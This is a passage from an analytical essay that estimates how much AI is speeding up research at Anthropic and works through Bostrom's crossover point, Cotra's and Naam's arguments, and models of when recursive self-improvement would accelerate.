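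However, AI may have caused only part of the speed-up, so Cotra widens her range to between 2 and 3 times. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, as METR tentatively estimates, and other improvements in research caused the rest, then AI made research advances arrive roughly 1.9 to 2.1 times as fast, which is at the bottom of Cotra's range.

### From research advances to labour

Researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

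Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of research advances is proportional to

labour^½ × compute^½

To make research progress 2.5 times as fast without extra chips, a laboratory needs 2.5², or 6.25, times the labour. For Cotra's range of 2 to 3 times, it needs 4 to 9 times the labour.

Greenblatt prefers an exponent of 0.55 for labour but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The table shows how much the choice matters. Every row assumes that the exponents for labour and compute add up to 1 and that experiment compute grows no faster than usual.

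| Exponent for labour | Labour needed for research advances 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (labour matters more) | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (equal) | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 0.33 | 8 times | 16 times | 27 times |
| 0.3 (compute matters more) | 10 times | 21 times | 39 times |

The estimate of labour needed depends more on the exponent than on f. Changing f from two thirds to one half raises the required multiple of research labour from 6.3 to 9, while changing the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 raises it from 3.7 to 21.

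Spending data can help to estimate the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's share of the budget equals its exponent. Otherwise the laboratory could make faster progress by moving money from one input to the other. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of a third would imply that labour had risen 16- to 27-fold, well above Cotra's estimate. But the cost of training models includes the final training runs as well as the research, so labour's share of the research budget alone would be higher.

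In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take far more labour than Cotra does. Its staff were reporting a fourfold uplift, and it thought a doubling would take roughly ten times as much, or about fortyfold, which is close to the bottom right of the table. Greenblatt was very sceptical and put the figure at 5.3. He says a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic's progress has since roughly doubled while its staff report an uplift far below 40, so the April estimate was probably too high.

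### Experiment compute as a limit

In these formulas, labour can make up for a shortage of compute without limit, although each further gain takes more labour. Extra labour may speed up real research only up to a point. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other, so even unlimited labour would make research only about 30 times as fast.

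A ceiling that high makes little difference to a doubling. If labour and compute have equal weight in Forethought's formula, 7.7 times the labour makes research advances come 2.5 times as fast, and 12 times the labour makes them come 3 times as fast. With a much lower ceiling, where unlimited labour could only double the rate of research advances, AI labour could not have made them come 2.5 times as fast. If labour caused the speed-up at Anthropic, the speed-up is some evidence against a very low ceiling.

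There is little direct evidence about where the ceiling lies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined having abundant AI labour. Most thought the time it takes to run experiments would be the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

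The calculation also assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its usual rate. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably expanded it as AI made researchers more productive. If experiment compute rose in step with labour, each would need to rise only 2.5- to 3-fold, instead of labour alone rising 6- to 9-fold. Cotra's answer therefore depends mainly on how much experiment compute matters and how much of it Anthropic added, and Anthropic has not published either figure.

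### Why the uplift has to keep growing

Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips was enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. At the faster pace, that difficulty increases more quickly, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. AI's uplift therefore has to keep rising just to hold progress at double its old pace. For this reason, Cotra raises her estimate of the required uplift from a range of 4 to 9 times to about 10 times, but she stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

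This adjustment may be too small. Suppose research normally triples effective compute each year, and advances now come 2.5 times as fast. After three months, research has raised effective compute to about 1.5 times what it would have been at the normal pace. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort (labour and compute combined) normally has to triple with each threefold gain to keep the pace steady, so it now has to increase by a further factor of 1.5. Under Cotra's square rule, this means increasing labour by a factor of 2.3, which raises the labour requirement from 6.3 to 14 times. After six months, it would be 32 times.

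On those assumptions, a tenfold uplift would sustain the faster pace for only about two months. If ideas get harder to find at half the assumed rate, the required uplift is ninefold after three months and 14-fold after six. If the uplift really is about tenfold, this suggests that AI became the main cause of the acceleration only recently, that ideas are getting harder to find only slowly, or that labour matters more than Cotra assumes. Extra experiment compute could also explain it.

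### The twelvefold uplift that staff report

Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that the company's internal models give them an uplift of about 12. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but the range around the estimate is so wide that many other figures would also have fit.

Anthropic employees' estimates of how much more productive AI makes them have risen quickly. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, in which the average estimate was 2.5 times and answers ranged from 1.3 to 8. In March 2026, the median estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 times. Later reports gave a figure of 12 times for subsequent internal models.

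A small experiment makes some of this increase credible. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. People using Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

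If Opus 4.6 really gave an uplift of 2.5, Fable 5 would give about 4.5. Anthropic's internal models would have to be 2.7 times as helpful as Fable 5 to reach 12. The experiment also involved a single task with a clear score, the kind of work where AI tends to do best. Because nobody in the experiment worked without AI, it cannot show whether the original 2.5 was right.

That starting point could well be too high. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for the same error would reduce 12 to 8. Greenblatt thought in April that the true uplift was about 1.55 when staff reported 4. If staff still exaggerate as much, the true figure is a little under 5. In METR's survey of technical workers, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier findings of exaggeration.

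Code output also suggests a lower figure. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, starts from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding and other work matter equally, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8, if AI helps only with coding, and 3.2 if it also makes the other work 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, because some of the extra code is probably long-winded or barely useful.

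In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research advances come 1.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. This accounts for about half of the increase needed to double the pace of progress. Kwa's figures describe the second quarter of 2026, so stronger models may have supplied the rest by October, but so could extra experiment compute.

### How much better models add to research

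A labour uplift measures how much AI helps at one moment, but whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much that help grows as models improve. In their METR note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the effect of better AI models on research progress the most uncertain relationship in their economic model.

The paper asks when AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They follow a gain around a loop in which better training methods make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort finds better methods. Acceleration sustains itself if

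return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from better methods > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. The authors estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the gain in capability from better methods at about 6.5. The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

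The authors have almost no direct evidence of how much effort each point adds, so they make a rough estimate from staff reports. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If the uplift has since risen from 1 to 4, each point has added about 9 percent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. This is below the 15 percent threshold, even with an uplift that the authors think is very likely an overestimate.

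Labour is also only part of research effort. If effort grows with the square root of labour, a fourfold rise in labour only doubles effort, which is about 4 percent per point over the 16 points. To average 15 percent per point, effort would have had to rise about ninefold. Cotra's tenfold rise in labour would raise effort only about threefold.

This evidence is weak, however, because an average over 16 points could hide a much larger effect from the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and Whitfill and Cunningham say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

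Acceleration could also begin and then stop. The paper gives the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles, but further improvements to that process achieve almost nothing. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low ones. The robot would speed up the harvest at first but contribute much less once the low branches were bare.

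### What a tenfold uplift does not show

If AI labour simply adds to human labour, a tenfold uplift means AI does nine units of work for every unit people do, so it supplies 90 percent of the labour. This leaves a lot of room for error in Cotra's estimate, since AI supplies more than half of the labour at any uplift above 2.

AI's share falls to about half only on much less favourable assumptions. If AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up and experiment compute rose in step with labour, the uplift would be about 1.9 to 2.1 before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI would then supply 46 to 51 percent of the labour.

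Cotra compares the uplift to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside the company, not to giving each one nine extra colleagues. Ten people usually achieve less than one person working ten times as fast, because they have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence. If AI agents have the same trouble working in parallel, they would have to do the work of more than nine extra colleagues per researcher to produce a tenfold uplift.

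Even if the uplift really is tenfold, we can't tell from that alone how much the laboratory still needs its people. If AI did 90 percent of the labour on every project instantly and only people could do the remaining 10 percent, the uplift would also be tenfold.

If AI labour adds to human labour, losing all the human researchers would slow progress by only 5 percent under the square-root rule, but if people have to do the last tenth of the work, losing them would stop progress.

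Doubling the amount of AI labour would raise the uplift from 10 to 19 in the first kind of laboratory and leave it unchanged in the second. But if AI learned to do half of the remaining tenth, the uplift in the second would double to 20.

Cotra's calculation cannot distinguish between these laboratories, because it estimates the total amount of labour from the pace of progress, regardless of who could do the work alone. METR found separately that AI could still achieve little on its own, which suggests that Anthropic still needs its human staff, even if the uplift is tenfold.

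## Working out what the crossover implies for the speed of improvement

A laboratory whose AI does nine tenths of the research labour has passed the crossover by that measure. Its progress could still be speeding up, holding steady or slowing down, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Bostrom expected it to speed up. In Box 4 of *Superintelligence*, he writes of a strong feedback loop that "sets in around the crossover point" and makes the rise to superintelligence faster than it would otherwise be. The arithmetic in his two worked examples is right, but neither shows that anything special happens at the crossover.

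### Bostrom's two trajectories

In one example, recalcitrance stays at a constant value k, the AI supplies all the effort, and its effort equals its intelligence, I. Then

dI/dt = I/k

where dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence increases. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so intelligence keeps doubling in the same length of time. If k is 12 months, it doubles every 8.3 months.

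Since nobody else contributes, this AI is already far beyond the crossover, and the example can't tell us what happens on the way there. To find out, we can put back a constant amount of outside effort, c:

dI/dt = (c + I)/k

If recalcitrance is constant, the percentage growth rate is now (1 + c/I)/k. It is high while the AI is weak, because outside effort is then large compared with the AI's intelligence. As the AI improves, the rate falls to 2/k at the crossover, where I = c, and then towards half that, 1/k. The AI's own effort keeps the rate from falling to zero but doesn't make it rise.

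Bostrom's other example is more dramatic. It begins with outside effort of c and an AI that does not yet contribute much to its own design. The AI's capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of improvement in chips and software combined. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, recalcitrance has to fall as 1/I, meaning that a system twice as capable is half as hard to improve. This gives

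dI/dt = cI

When the AI reaches the crossover, it contributes as much as everyone else, so total effort has doubled and

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. To check these figures, note that growing from I₁ to I₂ takes

(1/c) × ln[ I₂(c + I₁) ÷ I₁(c + I₂) ]

and that 1/c is about 26 months if outside effort alone doubles capability in 18. Going from c to 2c therefore takes 26 × ln(4/3), or 7.5 months, and going from c to infinity takes 26 × ln 2, or 18 months.

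Bostrom says that the examples are only illustrations and that physical limits would stop the growth. *Superintelligence 6* likewise treats the curve in his chart of the transition as an example rather than a prediction. The assumption that constant effort produced the historical pace is a more serious problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. If chips kept improving partly because more people worked on them, recalcitrance did not fall as fast as 1/I. Bostrom's example then attributes progress that came from growing effort to falling recalcitrance, and the rise to infinity in 18 months depends on this misattribution.

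### Counting the AI's earlier help

In the example with falling recalcitrance, each doubling takes 18 months up to the crossover, and the next takes 7.5 months. The drop is sudden because the example ignores the AI's help before the crossover. If an AI contributes c at the crossover and its effort is proportional to its capability, it was contributing c/2 one doubling earlier and c/4 two doublings earlier.

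If we count the AI's contribution as I throughout, the last three doublings before the crossover take 15.3, 13.3 and 10.5 months, and the next two take 7.5 and 4.7, with no break at the crossover. The system also reaches the crossover 15 months sooner, because the first three doublings take 39 months instead of 54.

When the AI supplies a third of the total effort, improvement is 1.5 times as fast as it would be with outside effort alone. It is twice as fast when the AI supplies half, and three times as fast when it supplies two thirds. Bostrom is therefore right that feedback makes progress faster than it would otherwise be, but it does so before the crossover as well as after it.

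Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the general argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so if many people are trying, someone will probably make the worse version first. In Bostrom's example, once we count the AI's earlier help, its share of the effort takes three and a half years to rise from a tenth to a half. The evidence from 2026 fits this pattern so far, since AI was speeding up research considerably while it could still do little research alone.

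However, growth that starts gradually can still finish quickly. In the same example, the AI's share rises from half to nine tenths in 15 months, and all the remaining growth, to infinity, takes less than three more months. This is consistent with Christiano's argument. He expected world output to double within four years before it first doubled within one year, and even the four-year doubling would be very fast by historical standards.

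Bottlenecks could also make progress less smooth than we would expect from Christiano's argument. If AI instantly does 90 percent of every project and people do the rest, output is 10 times what people could achieve alone. If AI does 99 percent, output is 100 times as high. Automating the last 1 percent removes the human limit, so only other limits remain, such as the compute available for experiments. Mediocre automation still comes before complete automation, but the final small gains in ability could have much larger effects than the earlier ones.

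### The condition for acceleration

We can work out when growth accelerates for any steady trend in recalcitrance. Suppose recalcitrance varies as I to the power b. If b is 0, recalcitrance is constant. If b is −1, it falls as 1/I, as in Bostrom's more dramatic example, and if b is 1, it rises in step with intelligence. Choosing units to avoid an extra constant,

dI/dt = (c + I) ÷ I^b

The percentage growth rate is this divided by I, or

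(c + I) ÷ I^(1+b)

Now let I rise by 1 percent. If the system supplies a share s of the total effort, where s = I/(c + I), total effort rises by s percent. The denominator rises by 1 + b percent: 1 percent because the same absolute gain is now a smaller percentage, and b percent because recalcitrance has changed. The growth rate therefore rises only if

s > 1 + b

At the crossover, s is one half, so growth starts to accelerate there only if b is −1/2. If b is −3/4, acceleration starts when the system supplies a quarter of the effort, and if b is −1/4, it starts at three quarters. If b is −1 or less, any contribution from the system is enough. If b is 0 or more, acceleration never starts, because the system cannot supply more than all of the effort.

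The table shows how long successive doublings of capability take in three cases. To make them easy to compare, all three have the same doubling time of 10.5 months just before the crossover.

| System's share of effort during the doubling | Months if b = −1 | Months if b = −1/2 | Months if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% to 20% | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| 20% to 33% | 13.3 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| 33% to 50% | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
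| 50% to 67% | 7.5 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| 67% to 80% | 4.7 | 9.4 | 18.7 |
| 80% to 89% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 21.5 |

The crossover is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion. When b is −1, growth is already accelerating long before the crossover, and when b is 0, it is still slowing down long afterwards. When b is −1/2, the growth rate stops falling and starts rising at the crossover, but the change is inconspicuous because the rate stays within about 6 percent of its minimum while the system's share rises from one third to two thirds.

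Acceleration here means a rising percentage growth rate. For intelligence to increase by more units each year than the year before, the weaker condition s > b is enough. Under this condition, the crossover is the tipping point if b is 1/2. If b is 1, the yearly increase levels off, which is Benthall's case of rising recalcitrance.

### Two recent versions of the condition

Cunningham and colleagues use an equivalent test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which two effects of a 1 percent improvement must add up to more than 1. The first is its direct effect on how hard the next improvement is to find, written −b, and the second is its effect through the AI's help with research, written s. They stress that full automation would not guarantee this, because b would still have to be negative even with s at its maximum of 1. Good was therefore wrong to think that an explosion would "unquestionably"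 follow once machines could design better machines.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives another version, using the reproduction number from epidemiology. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, an improvement in AI sets off a growing series of further improvements if the feedback is stronger than the rate at which research gets harder. In the notation used here, Burtsev's reproduction number is s ÷ (1 + b), and the threshold is 1.

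Burtsev's simulations show that the pace of progress is a poor guide to whether feedback has crossed this threshold. Without feedback, the model takes 96 years to reach the capability level Burtsev labels superintelligence. With feedback that never reaches the threshold, it takes 74 years. In a third run, feedback rises slightly above the threshold and falls back below it well before the model reaches human-level AI, yet the time still drops to 25 years. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts, but they support Burtsev's warning that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled therefore doesn't settle whether the feedback there can sustain itself.

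The two models predict different effects when a laboratory hires more people. In Bostrom's sum, hiring raises c, which speeds up progress but lowers the system's share and so moves the laboratory away from the threshold. In Burtsev's basic model, AI multiplies the effort of everyone involved, so hiring speeds up progress without changing the threshold. Bostrom's version suits AI that replaces researchers, while Burtsev's suits AI that makes each researcher more productive.

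Both versions describe what would happen if outside effort stopped growing, but in practice it is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If outside effort grows as quickly as the AI's capability, progress accelerates whenever b is negative, however small the AI's share. That acceleration would depend on continued hiring, so it would not be self-sustaining.

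Progress could also accelerate without AI doing any research. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration by itself if it is strong enough, and they consider it obvious that some of it is already happening inside AI companies. An AI that only answered customers' questions could therefore help cause an explosion without getting near the crossover.

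### Finding a scale

Grace complained under *Superintelligence 6* that Bostrom estimates neither the growth in effort nor the location of the crossover. She argued that at least one of these would have to be fairly unusual for one project to take over the world.

The lack of a numerical scale for capability matters less for identifying the crossover, which depends only on each side's share of the effort. We can say that an AI does half of the research without knowing how intelligent it is. But we need b to work out what that share implies for the speed of improvement, and we cannot calculate b without such a scale.

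Choosing such a scale is hard because the same progress can correctly be described as steady or exponential, depending on the measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds that a program will beat a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Ord argues that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

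Bostrom's equation suggests a way around it, because setting the AI's effort equal to its intelligence in effect measures intelligence by how much research the AI can do. A practical substitute is the efficiency of training and running models, since an AI that needs half the computing power can do twice as much work on the same chips. Ord points out that this describes growth in the amount of AI labour and leaves out any increase in intelligence, so it gives something like a lower bound on what could happen.

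With efficiency as the scale, we can estimate b by comparing the growth rates of research effort and efficiency. At a steady pace, research effort has to grow 1 + b times as fast as efficiency. The table combines Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples each year with published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied value of b | AI's share of research effort when acceleration starts |
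|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.2 | Never |
| 3-fold | 0 | Never |
| 3.5-fold | −0.12 | 88% |
| 10-fold | −0.52 | 48% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the tipping point is very close to the crossover, as Bostrom thought. If the 3.5-fold estimate is right, the tipping point comes much later. If efficiency only triples each year, it never comes. The two higher estimates both cover all stages of training, so the disagreement does not come only from which stages are included.

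These shares refer to all research effort, including experiment compute. If labour and compute matter equally and compute stays fixed, AI cannot supply more than half of the effort, even if it does all of the labour. It would have to do about 95 percent of the labour to reach the tipping point in the tenfold case, and could not reach it at all in the 3.5-fold case. But more efficient methods also make models cleverer. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency added 2 percent to the AI's research labour, this would cancel out the effect of fixed compute, and the percentages in the table would apply to labour alone.

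This only partly answers Grace. It shows how to locate the tipping point, but the available estimates are not enough to tell whether it exists.

### Fizzling out or running away

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that self-improvement would either fizzle out or run away. His prediction concerns sustained recursion, where an AI keeps improving whatever it uses to improve itself. Steady progress would require improvements to get harder at just the right rate.

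The condition partly supports Yudkowsky. Once the AI supplies nearly all of the effort, its growth rate is proportional to I to the power −b. Growth is steady only if b is exactly 0. It eventually runs away if b is negative and slows down if b is positive.

But the growth rate can change slowly. As the AI becomes a thousand times as capable, its growth rate falls by only half if b is 0.1 and only doubles if b is −0.1. In practice, a fairly wide range of values of b would look like steady exponential growth, so gradual progress doesn't require b to be exactly zero.

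Yudkowsky could reply that the plausible range for b is much wider than that. If b is −1/2, a thousandfold improvement raises the growth rate 32-fold. Even with a small positive b, AI that became a thousand times as capable while its growth rate slowly declined would still transform the world. "Fizzle" suits cases where research gets hard quickly, such as b = 1, much better than cases where b is just above 0.

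### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but doubts that this process would run away even if it were fully autonomous. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's main arguments. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short chunks of research, and that because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. In Naam's view, accelerating progress would also take exponentially more of other resources, such as computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

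This last argument looks weaker now, because less than six weeks after the essay appeared, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Naam's best reply is that an acceleration does not show that the loop can sustain itself, since staff and computing power were growing too. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas take a similar position. According to Smith, they accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last.

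Naam's multiple depends heavily on how much AI really helps researchers. His chart of the loop's strength draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. In a loop 5 to 10 times too weak, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent. If research effort grows with the square root of labour, this corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.6 to 2.6 by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8.

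Kwa's best guess of 2.5 for Anthropic is within that range, so Naam's multiple is plausible for the middle of 2026. But if we accept the staff's own estimate of a fourfold uplift, the loop is about 3.5 times too weak. If we also treat that uplift as a fourfold rise in total research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues do in their rough calculation, the loop is only 1.7 times too weak. All of these figures put AI below the threshold, but they differ greatly on how much further it would have to go.

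They are also averages over a period when AI's help was growing quickly. Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Smith quotes, expects that growth to continue. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI improves this quickly wherever it can practise thousands of times and check its answers, and that it can do both in AI research.

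This is a strong reply to Naam's argument about short chunks of research, because that argument describes what AI could do at one moment. The reply is weaker for parts of research that are expensive to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks such as making models run more cheaply, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, and less with finding better network designs. If progress depends on both, the harder part could limit overall progress even if the easier part speeds up greatly.

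Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, says he could be the next to do so, and asks for better data. In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham list many things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including AI skills that help with only some algorithms and shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

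### Benthall's limits on self-modification

Naam's argument is about how strong the feedback is now. Benthall makes the more theoretical argument that a system can't improve very far by modifying itself. Benthall focuses on prediction, because almost any skill involves predicting what will happen, and considers an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Such an agent has four ways to predict better.

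An agent can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It could start with better assumptions about the world, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data. Finally, it can collect more informative data. Benthall finds no fixed limit to this, but how hard it is depends on the agent's surroundings. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving further, therefore becomes infinite for the first three, and an agent that wants to keep improving needs hardware and data from outside.

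These limits are real, but Benthall does not estimate how far away they are. A limit has little effect on a system far below it, and AI in 2015 was evidently very far below these. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the computing power needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Some ceilings are much closer. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs chips at half their maximum efficiency, which no AI could more than double. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion for research in general. As researchers use up the gains from a given approach, the reproduction number falls below 1 and self-amplification stops, although a new approach, such as a better network design, can restart it.

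Benthall's argument also applies to a program that rewrites itself in isolation, which is a narrower system than the one that matters in 2026. Such a program can't buy chips or collect data, but a company can do both, and its AI can help. The company can also find better starting assumptions by testing many network designs and keeping those that learn fastest. Benthall could rightly count those tests as data from outside the agent, but they are a normal part of AI research.

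Data could still become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides, including an argument that most improvements in training methods let models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely. If most improvements don't do this, AI might keep getting better at research on algorithms while improving more slowly at work where good data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it could happen without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

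Benthall presents the argument as a reason to take recalcitrance seriously and admits that it is not decisive. The argument gives good grounds for expecting b to rise eventually, but it does not show whether b is negative now.

### How long each generation takes

Bostrom's rise to infinity in 18 months also depends on improvements feeding back instantly. In practice, an AI has to help build a successor before the successor can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, for example, there are at most 18 generations in 18 months, and each adds a finite amount of capability.

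If each model in Bostrom's more dramatic example works at a fixed level of ability for six months before its successor takes over, capability grows only about fourfold in the 18 months after the crossover. Under Bostrom's equation, it would be infinite by then. It grows about 220-fold in three years and about 12,000-fold in three and a half. This is still faster than exponential growth, but people would have much longer to notice and respond.

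Burtsev finds a related limit. More researchers and chips can make each development cycle more productive, but the effects of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effects can at most double every six months.

Shortening the cycle can therefore matter as much as increasing AI's share of the work. If the laboratory in the example replaced its models every three months instead of every six, its AI would be about 1,400 times as capable two and a half years after the crossover, rather than 28 times.

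## Forecasting when the remaining measures will pass one half

AI probably already does more than half of the research labour at Anthropic, but some other measures had probably not reached one half there by October 2026. Claude led only 26 percent of the research work in August, AI accounted for perhaps 38 percent of the company's progress, and AI could do little research without people. Most published forecasts instead give dates for superintelligence or the automation of some kind of work, so we have to work out how each event relates to the crossover.

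### Extending Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic built an index by having Claude rate AI's part in hundreds of kinds of task, and the writer Benjamin Todd extended it. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's reading that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

Claude's share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Several curves pass through both figures, and the forecast dates depend heavily on which one is used. The table treats the February figure as exactly 1 percent.

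| Curve | Claude leads 50% of the work | 73% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling | September 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | October 2026 | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| Straight line | February 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 |
| S-curve that levels off at 40% | Never | Never | Never |

Todd's dates fit the straight line, which reaches about two thirds in mid-2027 and well over 90 percent by the end of that year. This line is the slowest of the curves here that reach 100 percent, so the dates are not reckless. But the early part of an S-curve is very weak evidence of where it will level off, and the method simply assumes that Claude can eventually lead everything.

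The 73 percent column matters for the crossover because AI does half of all the labour once it leads about 73 percent of the tasks. This assumes that AI does 60 percent of the work on tasks it leads, 30 percent where it collaborates and 10 percent elsewhere. Under the more generous assumptions used earlier, it had already passed half in August. Full automation requires AI to do whole tasks autonomously, and the share of tasks it did this way was still zero in August, so there is no trend to extend.

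The rise could level off if people run out of time to supervise agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents staff used interactively ran six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which may ease the problem.

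Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, objected to the exercise in September, arguing that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating a process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and ship only moderately faster. Narayanan expects the same as Claude's share approaches 100 percent, with people doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which weakens his claim about speed. But METR also found that AI could do little alone, so his claim that people will still be needed holds.

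### Letting the speed-up compound

Cotra instead starts from the pace of progress, arguing in November 2026 that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her projection does not give a date for the crossover. Her estimate of a tenfold labour uplift implies that AI's share of research labour passed one half some time ago.

A simple calculation shows how compounding can work this quickly. An "old year" here means the progress Anthropic used to make in a year. Anthropic's pace is now about two old years per year. If that pace doubles with every further old year of progress, the next old year takes 4.3 months, the one after it 2.2 months and the one after that 1.1 months. The infinite series takes less than nine months in total. If the pace doubles only with every two old years, the series takes 17 months.

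It is hard to say whether the slower or the faster version is closer. Davidson notes that Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress while AI's help was growing so quickly, which fits the slower version. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI's help grew mostly in 2026, that growth spanned less progress, and the faster version looks better.

Both versions ignore the time it takes to train each successor and assume that a shortage of chips for experiments never caps the pace. Davidson considers such a cap plausible at several times today's pace, and METR's evidence counts only against caps at a much slower pace. Some methods may also work only in larger training runs, so a laboratory could not discover them until it had more chips. METR's finding of no serious bottleneck covers only the next 12 months, and METR was not confident in it.

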